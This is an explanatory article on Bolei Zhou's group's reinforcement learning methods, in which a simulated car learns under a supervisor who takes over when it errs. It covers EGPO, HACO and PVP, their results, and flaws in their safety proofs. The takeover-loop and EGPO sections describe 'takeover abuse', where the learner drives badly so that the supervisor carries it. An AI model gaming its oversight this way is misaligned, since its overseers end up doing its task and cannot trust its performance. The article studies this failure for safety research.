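# Bolei Zhou's work on safe reinforcement learning from expert and human takeovers

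## Why train a driving program with a supervisor at the controls?

Reinforcement learning from takeovers trains a program to act, for example to drive a car, while a supervisor watches and takes the controls whenever the program errs. Bolei Zhou, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has developed several such methods for simulated driving with colleagues since 2021. They modeled the methods on driving lessons. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a student with a learner's permit who drives freely while an instructor stands by. When something risky happens, the instructor takes over, avoids the accident, and thereby shows the student how to handle it. In the group's work, a neural network, the learner, takes the student's place. The supervisor is at first another trained program and later a person.

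Zhou finished a PhD at MIT in 2018, according to UCLA Samueli's profile *Bolei Zhou*, and moved to UCLA in January 2022. Zhenghao Peng worked under Zhou for the whole period, first as a master's student at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and then as a doctoral student at UCLA, according to Peng's CV. Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), published in 2021, used a program as the supervisor. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) put a person in that role in 2022. Quanyi Li, then at a research centre in Hong Kong, shared first authorship with Peng on both. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), dated 2023 in the publication list of Zhou's Vision and Autonomy Intelligence Lab, keeps the human supervisor but changes the learning rule.

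### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats a drive as a series of steps. At each step the learner receives a state $s$, which includes information such as the car's speed and the distances to nearby vehicles, and picks an action $a$, here an amount of steering and of acceleration or braking. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each possible action in each state, and training changes this policy. After every action the simulator returns a new state and a reward $r$, a number that scores the step. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole drive, with later rewards counting less. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. EGPO uses 0.99, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

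Most of what follows turns on the value function $Q(s,a)$. It is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. With an accurate $Q$, driving well is easy: in every state, take the action with the highest value. Nobody knows $Q$ at the start, though, so the program has to estimate it, and temporal-difference learning does this one step at a time. After a step from $s$ to a next state $s'$, the program moves its old estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

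$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose the only reward is 20 points for reaching the destination. EGPO's experiments give that reward, plus small ones for progress along the way. The last action before arrival gets a value of 20, the action before it 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and the one before that about 19.6. Over many drives, the value of arriving spreads back to the actions at the start of the route. In practice, a neural network estimates these values, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the update. HACO and PVP remove the reward but still spread values backward in this way, using a person's approval instead.

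### Trial and error, and why copying is no easy way out

A reinforcement learning program learns that an action is bad by trying it. A crash in a simulator is harmless, but the goal is a method that could one day train a real vehicle. Peng and colleagues concede that even when an algorithm penalizes danger, the program may have to encounter dangerous situations before it can learn to avoid them.

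The reward is a second problem. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) point out that a good driver overtakes, yields, makes emergency stops and negotiates with other drivers, and they consider it intractable to write a reward that produces all of this. The reward in the group's own simulator, described in *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), is a fairly good example. It gives points for forward movement along the lane, a smaller bonus for speed and 10 points for arrival, and deducts 5 for a crash or for leaving the road. It rewards giving way at a junction only insofar as that prevents a crash, and the speed bonus discourages it.

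The obvious alternative is to record a good driver and train the learner to copy the recordings, which is called behavior cloning. It needs no reward, and nobody crashes during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the states an expert visits. If mistakes didn't affect later states, a drive of $T$ steps would contain about $T\epsilon$ of them. But the first mistake can carry the car somewhere the expert never went, such as halfway over the lane marking, and the recordings don't show how to get back. The learner may then go wrong at every remaining step. With $T$ chances to slip and up to $T$ further mistakes after each slip, the number of extra mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. For a drive of 1,000 steps and an error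 rate of one in 10,000, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1 mistakes and $T^2\epsilon$ is 100.

This worst case does occur in some problems. Driving probably tolerates more error than most, because many slightly different actions keep a car on the road. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, where they contrast driving with the precise work of a robot arm. Heavy traffic presumably reduces that tolerance.

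Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the learner drive while the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reaches. The learner then retrains on everything collected so far. The extra cost now grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ now measured on the states that arise in training and $u$ the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. $u$ stays small where the expert can recover within a few steps.

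People make poor experts for this scheme. Mandlekar and colleagues calculate that a 30-second robot task with 20 decisions per second would require 600 corrections for every attempt. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) add that people steer badly when the car does not respond to them, and that the scheme leaves a half-trained learner in full or partial control of the vehicle. A takeover addresses these objections because the person drives the car without interruption until it is out of trouble.

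### The takeover loop

All three of Zhou's methods share one training loop. In HACO's notation it runs as follows.

1. The learner receives the state $s$ and proposes an action $a_n$ (the $n$ stands for novice).
2. The supervisor accepts or rejects it. The indicator $I(s,a_n)$ is 0 for acceptance and 1 for rejection.
3. The car executes an action $\hat{a}$. If $I = 0$, then $\hat{a} = a_n$, the learner's own proposal. If $I = 1$, then $\hat{a} = a_h$, the supervisor's action. The car never receives a blend of the two.
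4. The simulator moves to the next state. The program stores the state, the learner's proposal and, during a takeover, the supervisor's action as well.
5. The program updates the learner from the stored steps, and the loop starts again.

The supervisor's stored actions form what the authors call partial demonstrations, because they cover only the stretches of a drive where the learner needed help. The mixture that actually drives the car is the behavior policy:

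$$\pi_b(a|s) = \begin{cases} \pi_n(a|s) + G(s)\,\pi_h(a|s) & \text{if the supervisor would accept } a \\ G(s)\,\pi_h(a|s) & \text{if the supervisor would reject } a \end{cases}$$

$G(s)$ is the probability that the supervisor will reject the learner's proposed action in state $s$. If 70 percent of the learner's proposals in some state are acceptable, those reach the car unchanged, and the supervisor chooses the action the other 30 percent of the time.

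Training with a supervisor who can take over has an advantage over training on an expert's recorded drives, because it includes corrections from situations the learner got itself into, which the recordings lack. However, results during training reflect the driving of both the learner and the supervisor, so a learner can do well by driving so badly that the supervisor does the driving. Because of this failure, called takeover abuse, each method has to discourage takeovers in some way.

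The formula suits a program as supervisor better than a person. EGPO's supervisor checks every proposed action before the car executes it, and takes over if its own probability of choosing that action is too low. A person watches the car on a screen and presses a paddle or a button a moment after the action that caused the trouble. By then the learner may already be steering correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in HACO and soften the penalty for takeovers because of it.

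### Other ways to use a person's judgment

A person can also rate or compare drives after they end, but the group's main objection is that this doesn't protect the car during the drives. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, the current version of the PVP paper, acknowledge that ratings work where takeovers cannot. For example, a person can judge whether a six-legged robot walks well but cannot set the force at each of its joints.

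Another option is to stop the episode when danger is near. A simulator can then reset the car, but on a road, as Li and colleagues note, nobody can instantly return it to its starting point. Stopping also gives the learner no example of how to escape the danger.

Two earlier methods used takeovers. In HG-DAgger (HG means "human-gated"), the person decides when to take control and when to hand it back, and the learner imitates those recovery actions and an initial set of recorded drives. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), from Mandlekar and colleagues, also trains on the learner's actions that the person didn't override, but draws equal numbers of samples from the two groups so that the rarer takeovers count for more.

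Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments provide outside evidence on whether takeovers beat plain demonstrations. An operator trained a simulated robot arm to thread a rod through a ring, using the same amount of human-controlled data for each method. The arm succeeded 76.7 percent of the time with full demonstrations, 75.3 percent with HG-DAgger and 87.3 percent with IWR. On a second task, loading a coffee machine, the averages across three operators were 64.9, 69.6 and 87.5 percent. A variant of IWR that kept the robot's accepted actions but gave the takeovers no extra weight reached only 74.7 percent on the threading task. On that task, takeovers beat full demonstrations only when the learner kept its accepted actions and also gave the takeovers more weight. How a method uses takeovers seems to matter at least as much as having them.

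Zhou's group sees room for improvement in both methods because each copies actions step by step, without regard to where an action leads, and neither treats the rejected action as an example of what to avoid. Li and colleagues also write that these methods make no use of the learner's free driving, which is true of HG-DAgger but not of IWR. Kelly and colleagues consider HG-DAgger unsuitable wherever a person cannot quickly notice an unsafe situation and react to it, and this warning applies to the whole family of methods, including Zhou's.

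### MetaDrive and its two main measures

The group's main testing ground is MetaDrive, a driving simulator that Li, Peng, Zhou and others released in 2021. It assembles roads from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. The simulator picks a block at random, attaches it to an open end of the road, and discards it if it overlaps with existing blocks. After too many failed attempts, it removes the previous block and tries again. It can generate unlimited maps this way, so the group can test learners on roads they have never driven. Such tests are necessary because learners that practised on a single map did much worse on new ones in Li and colleagues' trials, and the gap closed as the number of training maps grew. EGPO's experiments use 100 scenes for training and 50 others for testing, and HACO's use 50 for each. The roads also have rule-driven traffic, scattered cones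 and broken-down vehicles.

The learner receives 240 distance readings from all around the car, with a range of 50 metres, much like those of a simple laser scanner. It also receives the car's speed, heading, steering and distance to the road's edges, and the relative positions of checkpoints about 50 metres apart along the route. It controls the steering, acceleration and braking. Because it receives no camera images, it doesn't have to recognise cars from pixels, and the task leaves out much of what makes real driving hard for machines.

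MetaDrive's designers gave up realistic graphics for speed, and it runs at up to 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC. But when Li and colleagues tested learners on road scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, those that had practiced on more generated maps did no better.

The MetaDrive results all use two measures. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the learner reaches its destination with no supervisor present. A safety violation is a collision with a vehicle or obstacle. Each violation adds 1 to a cost, which is reported per test episode or as a total over all of training. Neither measure means much alone, because collisions do not end an episode in MetaDrive's safety scenes. A car can hit a cone and still count as a success, and a car that never leaves the starting point has no violations. The cost also counts clipping a cone the same as hitting another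 car.

### What the authors want from human involvement

Zhou's public statements are general. His biography on the UCLA Computational Medicine page *Bolei Zhou* gives the aim as "interpretable and trustworthy human-AI interaction", and the Zhou Lab's website lists shared autonomy between people and AI among its areas of interest. Peng's homepage mentions agents that "align with human intent". The papers are more specific, but their claims belong to all the authors jointly.

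The claims for using a supervisor have widened over time. In 2021, Peng and colleagues wanted one mainly for safety during training and for faster learning. A year later, in HACO, Li and colleagues wrote of adding human knowledge that no reward could capture. They also began to count the demand on the person's attention as a drawback, since a tired supervisor corrects late or wrongly. In their work on PVP, Peng, Mo and their co-authors adopted the language of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, writing that a person's corrections bring "safety and AI alignment to the learning process".

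Zhou and his colleagues regard human behavior as better evidence of what people want than hand-written rewards, which can misstate it. People mostly take over when an accident is near or the car drives poorly, so the researchers treat the absence of a takeover as a sign of alignment, meaning that the learner is doing what the person prefers. This definition is sensible for a driving lesson but narrow, because a supervisor who has stopped paying attention also leaves the controls alone. Peng and colleagues list among PVP's limitations its assumption that people stay attentive throughout training and always demonstrate the behavior they want. The safety claim depends on the same people and holds only while they are at the controls.

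## How does EGPO use a trained expert as guardian, and what does its safety bound prove?

EGPO's supervisor is a program that Peng and colleagues call the guardian. It combines an expert policy $\mathcal{E}$, a neural network that already drives well, with a switch that decides when the expert drives. The expert draws its actions from a probability distribution. For any action $a$ that the learner proposes, the program can therefore compute $\mathcal{E}(a|s)$, the probability that the expert would have chosen it in the same state. The switch compares this number with a threshold $\eta$, called the confidence level:

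$$\hat{a} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a|s) \geq \eta \\ a_E \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot|s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the car approaches a row of cones and the expert nearly always steers left. The learner keeps control if it proposes a slightly gentler left turn, but if it proposes to accelerate straight ahead, the expert's action $a_E$ replaces the learner's for that step.

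The switch measures disagreement with the expert rather than danger itself, so a harmless action that the expert would rarely take also triggers a takeover. Peng and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a driving instructor also relies on judgment and has no external measure of risk. The choice matters because EGPO's reward covers only progress and arrival, with no penalty for collisions. Apart from lost progress, takeovers are the learner's only evidence that it was about to do something dangerous.

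### Learning from the expert's actions

The learner trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses one network to estimate the values $Q(s,a)$ and another as the policy. Training makes the policy more likely to choose high-value actions while keeping some randomness. SAC can learn from any stored step, whether the learner or the guardian chose the action, but takeovers are still a problem because the stored data doesn't include the outcomes of the learner's rejected actions.

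*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) explains why such gaps do harm. Training pushes a policy toward whatever action has the highest estimated value, so the policy tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Normally the program then tries the overrated action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. A program that learns only from recordings can't do that, and neither can EGPO's learner in the states where the expert overrules it, which are the states where a wrong estimate is most dangerous.

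Kumar and colleagues' remedy lowers the estimated values of the actions the policy prefers and raises those of the actions in the data. They prove that, with a large enough weight on this correction, the estimated value of the policy is very probably no higher than its true value. Individual actions can still be overrated. EGPO applies the correction only to takeover steps, by adding the following to the usual temporal-difference error:

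$$\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[Q(s, a_n)] - \mathbb{E}[Q(s, a_E)] \right)$$

Here $a_n$ is an action from the learner, $a_E$ is one from the expert, and $\beta$ is 3. If the network values the learner's action at 14 and the expert's at 12, the difference adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the error, which training reduces by lowering the 14 and raising the 12. Peng and colleagues do not prove that the original guarantee carries over to EGPO, where the data keep growing and come from both the learner and the expert.

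### Takeover abuse and the limit on takeovers

With only the switch and this correction, the learner falls into takeover abuse. Its value estimates come from drives in which heading for the edge of the road carries no penalty, because the expert steers the car back and the reward continues. Peng and colleagues write that the learner "deceives" the guardian, but the failure requires no intent. The value estimates are roughly accurate only when an expert is on board.

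When EGPO was trained without its limit on takeovers, the expert had to take over extremely often. The learner drove straight toward the road boundary and completed none of its test episodes. Li and colleagues saw the same failure in a single run of HACO, with a person as supervisor.

EGPO therefore maximizes reward subject to a limit, $C = 20$, on the expected number of takeover steps per episode. A separate network $Q^C(s,a)$ predicts how many takeover steps will follow an action, in the same way that $Q$ predicts reward. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, the policy then maximizes

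$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q^C(s,a)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each takeover step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an action that leads to a reward of 100 and 40 takeover steps scores 80. An action that leads to a reward of 90 and only 4 takeover steps scores 88, so it ranks higher.

Nobody knows the right weight $\lambda$ in advance. The usual approach, the Lagrangian method, raises $\lambda$ a little whenever takeovers exceed the limit and lowers it when they don't. Peng and colleagues found this highly unstable. The weight keeps growing for as long as takeovers exceed the limit, so $\lambda$ is still large when takeovers finally drop below the limit, and training swings between extremes. The team replaced this method with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool in control engineering. The excess $\delta$ is the average number of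 takeover steps per episode minus the limit $C$. The controller sets $\lambda$ to the sum of 5 times the current excess, 0.01 times the accumulated excess and 0.1 times the latest change in the excess.

If takeovers fall from 50 steps per episode to 30, the excess falls from 30 to 10, and the new weight is 50 + 0.4 − 2 = 48.4, down from about 150. With these settings, the current excess accounts for nearly all of the weight, so the penalty falls as soon as the learner improves.

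### What the 2021 tests found

EGPO's learner trained for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and was tested on MetaDrive scenes that were new to it. Each experiment ran five times with different random seeds. The comparison methods include SAC and another common algorithm, PPO, both in Lagrangian versions that limit collisions. Behavior cloning, DAgger and conservative Q-learning learned from 250,000 steps of driving by the same expert that supervised EGPO.

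| Method | Success rate | Safety violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 65% | 2.21 |
| Behavior cloning | 57% | 0.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 43% | 1.03 |

EGPO matched its expert's success rate with fewer than half as many violations, and it had close to zero collisions during training. Peng and colleagues don't explain why EGPO was safer than the expert. Behavior cloning had the fewest violations, but it averaged 15 km/h against EGPO's 27.5 and often failed to reach its destination.

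The 20-point lead over SAC-Lagrangian overstates EGPO's advantage, because SAC-Lagrangian learned from scratch while EGPO had an expert whose own long training isn't counted in the 200,000 steps. Conservative Q-learning is a fairer comparison because it used recordings of the same expert. It still finished 13 points behind EGPO, although its results varied by about 11 points between runs.

Zhou and his colleagues tested EGPO's parts by removing or replacing them one at a time. Success fell to 67 percent without the PID controller. It fell to 57 percent when they replaced the switch with a rule that called the expert whenever another vehicle or the road's edge came too close, a drop they attribute to the difficulty of writing rules for every danger. Removing the conservative Q-learning term lowered success by only 5 points, which is within the spread between runs, so the evidence for that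 term is weak. With the reward set to zero throughout, success was still 79 percent. Takeovers alone apparently gave the learner most of what it needed, and HACO later dropped the reward altogether.

When the threshold $\eta$ is zero, the expert never takes over and EGPO becomes ordinary SAC. Above 0.05, performance fell as $\eta$ rose, because the learner had less freedom to explore.

### The bound on training risk

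Peng and colleagues also offer a theorem about safety during training. It assumes that in every state the expert's probability of choosing an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$. Let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if an action leads to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is $V = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t I(s_t,a_t)$, the expected number of failures while learner and expert share the driving, with later failures counting less. The theorem is

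$$V \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma K'}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The switch accepts a set of actions in each state, and $K'$ is the size of the largest such set. If steering and pedals each range from −1 to 1, the full action space has an area of 4, so $K'$ is at most 4.

The proof starts from the risk of the expert driving alone, which is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and adds the risk of letting the learner act. The expert gives every accepted action a probability of at least $\eta$ and chooses unsafe actions with a total probability of at most $\epsilon$. Unsafe actions can therefore fill at most $\epsilon/\eta$ of the accepted set, which gives the bound its $1/\eta$ term. The $K'$ term accounts for accepted actions that are safe in themselves but leave the car in a worse position.

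With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $K' = 1$, the expert alone has at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 expected discounted failures, and the bound for the shared driving is 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12. A car that fails at every step would have 100, so the theorem would rule out constant failure but not frequent accidents.

The assumption about the expert is also strong, because it covers every state. A car doing 80 km/h one metre behind a stationary truck has no safe action left, so $\epsilon$ is 1 in that state and the bound is useless. The bound is therefore useful only if the car can never reach such a state. The expert in these experiments averaged 1.26 violations per episode of at most 1,500 steps, or at least 0.0008 per step, and its rate in the worst states must be higher.

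### A gap in the proof

There is a more basic problem. At one point the proof has to bound the probability that the learner chooses an unsafe action that the switch accepts. It does so by dropping the learner's policy from the integral:

$$\int_{\text{accepted}} \pi(a|s)\, I(s,a)\, da \;\leq\; \int_{\text{accepted}} I(s,a)\, da$$

This is valid only if $\pi(a|s)$ never exceeds 1, which is true for a finite list of actions. But steering is continuous, so $\pi(a|s)$ is a density, which must be multiplied by a width to give a probability and can itself exceed 1. If a learner always steers within a range of width 0.01, its average density in that range is 100. Less extreme policies can also exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution has a peak density above 1 when its standard deviation is below about 0.4.

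A small counterexample, which is not in the paper, shows that the theorem is false, not just that this proof of it fails. The agent has one control that runs from −1 to 1, and it faces the same choice at every step. Actions in a range of width 0.01 are unsafe. The expert has density 0.05 in that range and about 0.5 everywhere else, so its chance of an unsafe action is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per step. With $\eta = 0.05$, the switch accepts every action, and $K'$ is 2. The bound is then 0.05 × (1 + 20 + 198), or about 11. (Rounding $\epsilon$ up to 0.001 gives about 22.) But if the learner always acts in the unsafe range, the switch never stops it and it fails at every step, so the quantity the theorem bounds is 100.

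The repair is short and gives a simpler formula. Let $M$ be the highest density the learner's policy ever reaches. At any step, an unsafe action comes either from the expert, with probability at most $\epsilon$, or from the learner with the switch's approval, with probability at most $M\epsilon/\eta$. Adding these up over all discounted steps gives

$$V \leq \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{M}{\eta}\right)$$

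In the counterexample, $M$ is 100 and the repaired bound is 100.05, just above the true score. For a finite list of actions, $M$ is at most 1, and the bound of 12 from the earlier example shrinks to 2.1. So the published theorem is looser than necessary for discrete actions and false for the continuous actions EGPO uses. But the repaired bound gives little reassurance for a real driver. If the learner's steering and pedal inputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, $M$ is about 16 and the bound is 32. A useful guarantee would need a cap on $M$, which would require the learner to stay somewhat random. SAC encourages randomness but doesn't cap $M$.

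None of this affects the evidence that EGPO had almost no collisions in training, which comes from the experiments and not the theorem.

### The same bound with a person

HACO has no threshold $\eta$, because a person decides when to take over. Li and colleagues instead add a term $\kappa$ for missed takeovers, meaning unsafe actions that the person fails to stop. They state the result as

$$V \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma \epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right)$$

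The $\epsilon^2$ seems to be a slip. The second-to-last line of the derivation has a plain $\epsilon$, and the last line squares it without justification. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = \kappa = 0.001$ and $K' = 1$, the printed formula gives 0.21 expected discounted failures, while the formula with a plain $\epsilon$ gives 10.1.

HACO's proof has the same gap as EGPO's. Li and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as a probability, but their formula defines it as the volume of unsafe actions that the person would let pass. A small volume doesn't guarantee a small probability, because a learner can take all its actions from within that volume. If $\kappa$ is instead the probability at each step that the learner does something unsafe and the person doesn't stop it, the argument from the previous section gives $V \leq (\epsilon + \kappa)/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 with these numbers. This happens to be almost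 the same as the misprinted result. But this $\kappa$ depends on the learner as well as the person, and it has to stay small throughout training while the learner's mistakes keep changing, so nobody can measure it beforehand.

### Where does the expert come from?

An obvious objection to EGPO is that it requires a driver that has already been trained. Its expert learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with batches of 160,000 steps, a doubled cost for collisions and extra penalties for dangerous actions. EGPO's crash count leaves out the expert's crashes during that training. EGPO has therefore moved the unsafe exploration to an earlier stage, and anyone who already has the expert could use it instead of training a new driver.

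Peng and colleagues also tested weaker experts with success rates of 60 and 30 percent, taken from earlier points in the same expert's training. Training became more dangerous, and the resulting learners scored lower. They suspect that a half-trained expert takes over too erratically for the learner to learn from the signal.

They answer the objection by saying that a person can replace the program. In a preliminary trial, one person supervised the learner on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the learner reached 90 percent success, with a total safety cost equivalent to about 6 collisions. SAC-Lagrangian reached 94 percent on that map but needed 185,000 steps and had a safety cost of about 450. A policy trained by behavior cloning on 15,000 steps of the person's own driving never reached the destination. The results are encouraging for speed and safety, but a trial on one map can't show whether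 the learner would cope with new roads.

Zhou's group later took a different approach and tried to make poor program experts useful. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, blame EGPO's switch. They give the example of a learner that wants to overtake a slow car while its cautious expert wants to stay behind. EGPO's switch sees a disagreement and hands control to the expert every time, so the learner never completes an overtaking manoeuvre. Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares expected results instead. The expert takes over only if

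$$V^{\mathcal{E}}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_n}\left[Q^{\mathcal{E}}(s,a)\right] > \tau$$

$V^{\mathcal{E}}(s)$ is the expected reward if the expert drives from state $s$ onward. $Q^{\mathcal{E}}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the learner takes action $a$ first and the expert drives afterwards. The learner may do something the expert never would, as long as it lowers the expected reward by no more than $\tau$, set to 1.2. To estimate these values, the expert first drives alone for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, and ten networks are trained on the results. When their estimates for the learner's action differ too much, the expert takes over as a precaution. Instead of using EGPO's PID controller, the method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward just before each takeover.

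Xue and colleagues trained TS2C with strong, medium and weak experts, four runs each. It reached about the same performance with all three and surpassed the medium and weak experts, while EGPO stayed close to their level. TS2C also had fewer violations in training. EGPO did very badly with an expert trained by SAC because that expert was less random, so it gave most of the learner's actions a low probability and took over constantly. The threshold $\eta$ therefore depends on how varied the expert's driving is as well as on how good it is. EGPO did come first on a simple pendulum task with a single control, where small corrections to the expert are enough.

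The theory behind TS2C is less of an advance than it appears. Xue and colleagues prove that the shared driving earns at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ less than the expert alone, which here is 120 points of discounted reward. This guarantee is loose, since EGPO's expert earned about 390 points in an entire drive, before discounting. They also claim a better safety bound than EGPO's, because theirs grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ and EGPO's with its square. But the square comes from the $K'$ term, which the repaired bound doesn't have. Their bound also allows more collisions as the shared driving earns more reward than the expert, so a learner that earns the extra reward by taking risks still satisfies it.

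TS2C also needs a reward to estimate the values that its switch compares. Nobody supervises the expert during the 50,000 steps of preparation, and the expert may itself be a poor driver. TS2C suits a task with a good reward and no good driver. Ordinary driving is closer to the opposite case, since competent human drivers are easy to find and a complete reward is hard to write.

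## How do HACO and PVP learn from a person's takeovers without a reward?

HACO keeps EGPO's training loop but replaces the program expert with a person. It also drops the switch and the reward, which Li and colleagues had found redundant in their own trials. The learner must instead learn from when the person takes over, what the person does during takeovers, and which of its own proposed actions were rejected.

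### HACO's three aims

HACO trains the learner to choose actions the person would approve of, to keep its actions varied, and to need few takeovers. The policy maximizes the average of

$$Q(s,a_n) - \alpha \log \pi_n(a_n|s) - Q^{int}(s,a_n)$$

Here $Q$ is the proxy value, a learned score for human approval. The middle term, weighted by $\alpha$, is larger for less probable actions, so it favors variety. $Q^{int}$ predicts the future penalty for takeovers.

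To learn the proxy value, the program minimizes

$$\left(y - Q(s,\hat{a})\right)^2 + I(s,a_n)\left[Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\right]$$

The second part is EGPO's conservative term, with the person's action in place of the expert's. It applies only during takeovers, when $I = 1$. The first part is the temporal-difference error for the action $\hat{a}$ that the car executed. Its target is

$$y = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi_n(a'|s')\right]$$

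This target contains no reward, so all information about what people approve of comes from takeovers and then spreads backward to earlier states. Variety helps here too, because high values have few chances to spread if the learner seldom reaches the states people approve of.

To see what the network had learned, Li and colleagues placed the car at many positions in four traffic scenes and mapped the proxy values. The values were low around a merging vehicle and a row of cones. Where the car could pass another vehicle on either side, the right side had much higher values, which matched the person's preference. These are four chosen examples, but they show that takeovers alone can produce a sensible map of danger.

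The takeover cost builds up over time in the same way as a reward:

$$Q^{int}(s_t,a_t) = c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{int}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

EGPO adjusts the weight of its takeover penalty throughout training, while HACO fixes it at 1. HACO doesn't constrain the scale of $Q$, however, so if the conservative term keeps pushing proxy values apart, the takeover cost has less and less influence relative to them.

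### What one takeover costs

The simplest cost $c$ would be 1 for every takeover, but because people react late, it could punish a learner that is already braking for the obstacle. HACO compares the two actions instead:

$$c(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the actions, where each action is a vector with steering and pedal coordinates. If the person brakes hard with the wheels straight, their action is $(0,-1)$.

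- If the learner proposed gentle braking, $(0,-0.1)$, the arrows point the same way and the cost is 0.
- If it proposed a sharp turn without braking, $(1,0)$, the arrows are perpendicular and the cost is 1.
- If it proposed to accelerate, $(0,0.5)$, the arrows are opposite and the cost is 2.

The measure ignores how hard the car steers or brakes. If the person brakes hard and the learner brakes gently, the cost is 0, even if gentle braking would have sent the car into a stationary truck. If the learner steers right by 0.01 and the person steers left by 0.01, the cost is 2, although both are driving almost straight. The conservative term partly compensates because it still ranks hard braking above gentle braking.

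HACO assigns the cost only to the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the person objected to the action the learner proposed at that step. After it, the person is driving and the learner's proposals no longer affect the car. The cost therefore doesn't depend on how long the takeover lasts.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people time their takeovers. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marked times varied by over a third of a second, and for one operator, 13 percent varied by more than 3.3 seconds. At the 10 steps per second of the group's MetaDrive experiments, these gaps are about 3 and 33 steps. The cosine can avoid penalizing a correct action that happens to coincide with the takeover, but it doesn't penalize the earlier action that caused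 the trouble. Only the backward spread of $Q^{int}$ can penalize that action, and only if it regularly leads to takeovers.

The person's first action may also be a poor standard of comparison. *ROVE* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's success at wiping a whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 percent when the penalty moved to the very start of the takeover. The operator's first movements were made to align with the robot, and they contaminated the training signal. This problem is probably smaller in HACO, because a driver whose hands are already on the wheel has less adjusting to do.

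### Changing HACO one part at a time

The full method reached 83 percent success in MetaDrive, averaged over three runs. Success was 0 percent when a constant cost of 1 replaced the cosine. Li and colleagues report that the learner stayed at its starting point, which they attribute to mistimed takeovers. It must have moved in some episodes, though, because it averaged 23 points of reward, compared with 349 for the full method.

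Success was also 0 percent without any takeover cost, because the learner abused takeovers. In a third variation, the person took over less often but drove for longer each time, and success fell to 40 percent. This fits the cost rule, under which long takeovers give the learner many demonstrations but few cost signals. HACO's results therefore depend on how often and how long the supervisor takes over, which the algorithm doesn't control.

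Li and colleagues ran each of these variations once, to save human effort. The two complete failures are hard to attribute to chance, but the size of the drop to 40 percent is uncertain.

### PVP's labels of +1 and −1

PVP replaces HACO's proxy value and takeover cost with one value function. For each step of a takeover, the program fits the network so that the person's action has a value of +1 and the rejected action a value of −1. Temporal-difference learning without a reward spreads these values to the rest of the drive. Peng and colleagues write the full loss as

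$$J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h}\left[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\right]}_{\text{labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}_h \cup \mathcal{B}_n}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)^2\right]}_{\text{spreading}}$$

$\mathcal{B}_h$ stores the steps from takeovers, and $\mathcal{B}_n$ stores the steps the learner drove alone. In the spreading term, $a$ is always the action the car executed.

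Suppose the learner drives alone for a while and then reaches a state where the person has shown an action with a value of +1. The step before gets a value of 0.99, and the one before that gets 0.98. The value is about 0.90 ten steps back and 0.37 a hundred steps (10 seconds) back. Without passing values back to earlier steps, success in one MetaDrive run was 22 percent, compared with 86 percent for the full method.

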